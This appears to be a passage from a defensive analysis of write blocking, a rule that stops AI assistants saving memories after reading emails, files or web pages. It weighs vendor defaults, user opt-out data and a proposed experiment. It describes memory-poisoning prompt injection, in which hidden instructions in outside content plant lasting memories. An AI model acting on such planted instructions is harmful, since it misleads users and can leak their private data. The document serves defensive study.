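**The user's own words.** The objection is much less convincing for what users type themselves. In the earlier example, users had stated 27 of the 37 memories that write blocking lost. PerMIT would keep those 27 without any approvals, and so would any design that saves typed messages directly with their own label. If the assistant's own model then checked each of the other 10 once and wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of them, about one would be lost. Approvals, blocked actions and missing detail would therefore mostly affect the 10 facts from documents, which the assistant can often look up again.

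## Will vendors and users keep the protection on?

Vendors will probably decide whether the protection is on before users can. OpenAI includes a form of write blocking in Codex, its coding assistant, but leaves it off by default, and no large vendor appears to apply the rule throughout a general-purpose assistant. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people turn off a memory protection. The closest evidence is that people often click through or disable prompts and warnings that interrupt them. Write blocking doesn't interrupt anyone, so users may conclude that the assistant is forgetful and never look for a setting to turn it off.

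### Write blocking in Codex

Codex can carry information from one session (a "thread") into later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process waits until a thread has been idle for a while, picks out useful details such as a developer's stable preferences, and writes them to files on the developer's computer. The `disable_on_external_context` setting excludes threads that used web search, tool search, or a tool connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect outside services to an assistant).

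The setting discards more than the version of write blocking that Das and colleagues tested, because Codex saves nothing while a thread is active. One web search in the last minute can prevent Codex from saving anything the developer said in the previous hour. Such searches may be common, because OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* turns on web search by default, using an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. The setting may also let some outside text through, because OpenAI's examples of external context don't include files, and a code project from a stranger can contain hidden instructions.

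The sample configuration lists the setting as false. In an independent blog post, *MemMorph memory poisoning tool hijacking LLM agents Codex CLI memory integrity defence*, Vaughan (2026) also reports that the setting is off by default and advises teams worried about planted memories to turn it on.

Codex's memories are off by default too, so a developer who never opens the settings has no memories for an attacker to poison. The developers at risk are those who turn memories on in the app and never learn about the second setting, which OpenAI documents as a line in a configuration file.

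Losing a memory should matter less in Codex than in a personal assistant, because OpenAI tells developers to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or the project's documentation and to treat memories as a helpful extra. The protection should therefore have fairly little downside in Codex, but OpenAI still chose not to turn it on.

### ChatGPT agent, connected apps and Lockdown Mode

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read connected accounts. It launched without memory, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists this among the safeguards against prompt injection. OpenAI said it was worried that an injection could extract private information from memory, but turning memory off also prevents an injection from planting false memories. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in one test without the product's other safeguards, the model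 resisted only 67% of attempts to make it look up sensitive information in its visual browser and leak it.

OpenAI said it might revisit the decision, but it is unclear whether it did. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, doesn't mention memory and now directs users to a successor called ChatGPT Work. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026) lists memory among the successor's features that companies should govern. Memory has therefore probably returned, but the evidence is a passing remark in a security company's guide. In any case, the original decision affected users fairly little, because Plus subscribers could give the agent only 40 requests a month and ordinary chats kept memory.

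ChatGPT has a limited form of write blocking that stops it from saving new memories after some app calls and connected content. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, some sensitive sources and research workflows can also trigger the block. OpenAI doesn't list the cases, explain the reason or mention a way to override the block. The reference to sensitive sources suggests privacy may be part of the reason.

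Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's main optional defense against prompt injection, "does not change memory," according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as a deterministic setting that restricts how ChatGPT interacts with outside systems, which makes it harder for an injection to send private data to an attacker. *Lockdown Mode* also states that hidden instructions can still arrive in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page. Nothing in the description would stop those instructions from planting a memory. If the user later turned the mode off, the memory could influence ChatGPT without those restrictions.

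OpenAI also says Lockdown Mode isn't for everyone, because it disables or limits useful features such as agent mode and live browsing. Personal users have to turn it on themselves, and they can turn it off again for a single chat.

ChatGPT users can already block memory writes for one conversation by starting a temporary chat, which OpenAI says does not create or update memories. They could open a suspicious document there. This only helps people who see the risk beforehand, and saving the temporary chat turns it into a regular one that ChatGPT may use for personalisation.

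### Filters at Microsoft, and little detail from Google and Anthropic

Microsoft relies on recognising attacks. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, classifiers inspect content for malicious instructions and remove them before the system writes a memory. When Copilot explicitly writes a memory, a check called Task Adherence also compares the tool call with what the user wanted. Microsoft does not describe any general ban on saving after Copilot has read outside content.

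In the hotel example, this design should let the assistant save "I always want a quiet room" after reading the confirmation email, because the text is harmless and matches the user's wishes. It could probably save the booking dates too. But because the decision relies on models, a well-disguised instruction might also get through.

Microsoft's principles fall somewhere between this design and write blocking. Under them, a system should establish the user's intent and the source of the information before saving anything, and deterministic systems, rather than instructions to a model, should control access to memory. A company's administrators can set a policy that restricts memory-based personalisation, and its security staff can see in the logs when Copilot updates a memory.

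Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published a rule that stops Gemini or Claude from saving memories after reading an email or web page. That is only weak evidence that no such rule exists, because vendors keep parts of their defenses confidential. For example, OpenAI left details of attacks and updated safeguards out of its system card for ChatGPT agent to avoid helping future attackers.

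### What a default reveals about cost

Vendors may have made these choices because they tried write blocking and found that it lost too many memories. None of them has published such a test or said how many memory writes its protections stop.

Other explanations for leaving the protection off by default fit equally well. A vendor may believe that planted memories are rare, or worry more about data leaks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. It may also find the rule hard to combine with a background process that draws on many chats. Users can report a forgetful assistant as soon as they notice it, but someone with a planted memory may never find out, so a vendor that responds to complaints will tend to underestimate the benefit of the protection. At most, the default shows that the vendor expected the rule to do the vendor more harm than good, which doesn't tell us the size of the loss.

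Anthropic has been more open about how it reconsidered a different safety default. Claude Code, its coding assistant, used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which classifiers make these decisions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several of those plans.

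Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than the approvals people actually give, and it stopped charging users on those four plans for the classifier. It also says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes, though teams that chose it may have been more productive anyway.

Anthropic's experience suggests that vendors may tolerate little friction. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Anthropic thought even this rate could seriously hurt usability on long tasks if every mistake ended the session. Auto mode therefore has Claude look for a safer route after a refusal, and asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Write blocking, by contrast, rejects every harmless save in an exposed session and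 offers no other route.

Anthropic's decision suggests that if a vendor made write blocking the default and users complained, the vendor might replace the rule with a classifier similar to Microsoft's, which would block fewer writes. Users would still have some protection without changing a setting, but they would no longer have write blocking.

### How people treat approval prompts

Claude Code provides the best recent data on what users do when a protection gets in their way. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

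To test how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

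Testers had less at stake than real users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change it was making. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The drop fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after seeing them repeatedly.

Changes to the settings are closer to turning a protection off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. The 25% is a better guide to how often people work without the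 protection, because the 62% includes people who clicked once and may have kept the other checks. However, the 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more.

An earlier Anthropic study found that people give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. Growing trust could explain the increase. But the study's text, which also appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have wanted more independence from the start and taken time to change the settings. Cautious users may also have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions.

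### Browser warnings and Windows prompts

People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Chrome and Firefox to study how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The table shows how often they continued to the website anyway.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

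Most people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings. Chrome users ignored certificate warnings at more than twice the rate of Firefox users. The two browsers had different users, but they also presented the warnings differently, so design probably mattered. These figures measure single decisions to ignore a warning, not how many people turned the warnings off permanently.

User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, asks users for permission when a program needs administrator rights. Many users found it irritating, and they could turn it off. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010), in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, observed and interviewed 45 people and found that 69% did not use it correctly. Yet David Cross, a Microsoft manager, told a security conference in 2008 that 88% of Vista users had left it on. Microsoft had an interest in reporting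 a high figure, but even a somewhat lower one would mean that many people left the protection on even though they used it badly.

Disabling a protection can also be a sensible choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users often reject security advice because following it would take more time than it saves. One of his examples is an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. The average user's expected loss is

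0.01 × 10 hours × 3,600 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 second per day

By Herley's figures, security advice that takes more than a second a day to follow would waste more time than it saves, even if it stopped every attack. If write blocking made a user spend 15 seconds a week repeating a preference, it would take about two seconds a day, and the user would save time by turning it off. The result would change if a planted memory could leak years of private email, because Herley's estimate of ten hours would understate the harm. Some of that harm would also fall on the people who wrote the emails, which a user thinking only of their own time would ignore.

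### Why silent failure changes the comparison

| Protection | What the user notices | When | Easiest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warning | A warning in place of the page | Before the page opens | Click through or leave |
| User Account Control | A request for permission | Before the program gets administrator rights | Approve |
| Claude Code prompt | A question about one command | Before the command runs | Approve or add a rule |
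| Silent write blocking | Nothing, or a missing fact | Perhaps weeks later | Repeat the fact |

A Claude Code user who is tired of prompts knows what is causing the annoyance. A user whose assistant books a noisy room has to work backwards to a setting that took effect in another conversation. To turn write blocking off, the user has to notice the missing memory, work out that a protection caused it, find the switch, and decide to use it:

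P(off) = P(notice) × P(identify the cause) × P(find the switch) × P(turn it off)

Each probability assumes that the user has completed the earlier steps. With made-up values of 50%, 10%, 50% and 80%, only 2% of users would turn the protection off, even though most of those who found the switch would use it. A message such as "I didn't save this because I had opened an email" might raise the first two values to 90% each, and about 32% of users would then turn the protection off.

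The real values are unknown, but users are likely to misidentify the cause. OpenAI tells users that memory doesn't retain every detail, so a missing preference looks like normal behaviour. Users who think that memory lasts for only one conversation would not notice that anything was missing. People also rarely ask ChatGPT to save something, so they usually have no reason to think that a save failed.

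The vendor can see much more than users can, because it can compare the number of blocked memory writes with complaints about forgetting. If anyone links the forgetting to the blocked writes, it will probably be the vendor's staff, and because the vendor controls the default, they can then remove the rule for everyone at once.

If the assistant told users about each memory it dropped, they could re-enter the important ones in a new chat, but more of them would also look for a way to turn the protection off. Not telling them makes opt-outs less likely, but a user who keeps running into unexplained gaps might turn memory off completely or move to another product. With memory off, an attacker could not plant anything, but the user would also lose everything the protection was meant to keep safe.

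### What users may do instead of opting out

Even a user who understands the rule may find it easier to work around it. The simplest way is to repeat the preference in a new chat before opening any email. ChatGPT users can also add it to their custom instructions or correct the summary of what ChatGPT remembers, where that option is available. Gemini users can type a memory into the settings. With all of these methods, the assistant doesn't have to write the memory while an email is in its input, so the user's own statements are saved without weakening the protection.

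Pasting is riskier, because it doesn't set the flag. If the user copies the hotel's confirmation email into a fresh chat and writes "remember this", the assistant could save the contents, including any hidden instruction, even with the protection on. If the rule leads many people to paste regularly, the number who leave the protection on will overstate its benefit. PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted, which would prevent this if the software can detect when the user pastes.

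Some users may be unable to turn the protection off. OpenAI does not describe a setting that would let ChatGPT save memories when connected content blocks it from doing so. A user who dislikes the block could disconnect the connected app, but could then no longer search it through ChatGPT.

Employers can also make the choice for their employees. In a managed ChatGPT workspace, administrators can assign people to a Lockdown Mode role, whose restrictions apply even if another role would allow the restricted feature. Anthropic lets Claude Code administrators fix the permission mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. A company could manage write blocking in the same way. Its security staff would then choose between losing memories and risking an attack, and they may care more about the attack than an individual employee would.

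### How likely are opt-outs?

The case for expecting many opt-outs rests on people who use an assistant mainly for email. They lose the most memories and are the most likely to notice, and once one of them finds the cause and posts instructions online, others can follow them. Turning off write blocking would also take a single decision, whereas a Claude Code user has to approve each command until they change the settings. The figures from Claude Code show that many people will make a lasting change of this kind when a protection gets in their way often enough. And because users can't see when a block has stopped an attack, they would have only the lost memories to judge it by.

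However, nearly all the evidence of people disabling protections comes from protections that interrupt them. Claude Code can prompt a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, while write blocking requires none. Most users leave most settings alone, and they are less likely to change one if they don't know what it does. If write blocking keeps an assistant from saving a preference, the user can repeat it in seconds. User Account Control was far more annoying than a rule that works silently, yet about seven in eight users kept it on, if Microsoft's figure is right.

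The second case is stronger if the assistant blocks memory writes silently and the switch to turn this off is in the settings. Opt-outs would probably be rare among people who mostly chat and more common among heavy email users. If the assistant instead announced every dropped memory and linked to the switch, the Claude Code data would be a much better guide, and a large share of heavy users might turn the rule off.

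A vendor that wants to keep the rule could make the exemption temporary. Personal users can already turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat, after which the account's normal setting returns. With write blocking, a user could allow memories from one session that involves only trusted colleagues. An attack in that session could still plant a lasting memory, but the rule would still apply in later sessions.

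### A study that could decide it

If Codex's analytics record memory settings, OpenAI could already check what share of developers who turned memories on also chose to exclude threads with external context. That would count only people who sought out the protection, and the share is probably much smaller than the share who would keep it if it were on by default.

A direct test would randomly assign users of an email assistant with long-term memory to four groups:

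1. The assistant saves memories without write blocking.
2. The assistant uses write blocking silently and has a switch in the settings.
3. The assistant tells the user whenever it drops a memory and links to the same switch.
4. The assistant gives the same message, but the switch works only for the current session.

The study should run for at least three months, because people may not miss a memory until long after the system dropped it. Researchers would record how many people use the switch, how many exposed sessions still have the protection on, and how often people repeat facts or paste emails into new chats. They should also count people who turn memory off or disconnect their inbox. The first group, which has no write blocking, would show how often people do this anyway.

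The number of participants depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the opt-out rates in the two groups. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430 people per group, or around 1,700 in all. A vendor could recruit that many easily. Another safeguard, such as an injection classifier, should keep running for everyone, so that participants who use the switch still have some protection.

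Researchers could also use the logs to test the silent-failure argument. The logs show which memories the system dropped, so researchers can wait until a participant asks for something that depends on one of them, then ask the participant why the assistant didn't know it. If most people in the second group say the assistant is forgetful and few use the switch, while many in the third group turn the protection off, then the protection stays on because its failures are silent. If few people in either group opt out, people accept the loss even when they know about it, and vendors have less reason to hide it. If many people in the second group opt out, that would mean people trace the problem to its cause without help, and the experience with Claude Code would apply to memory after all.
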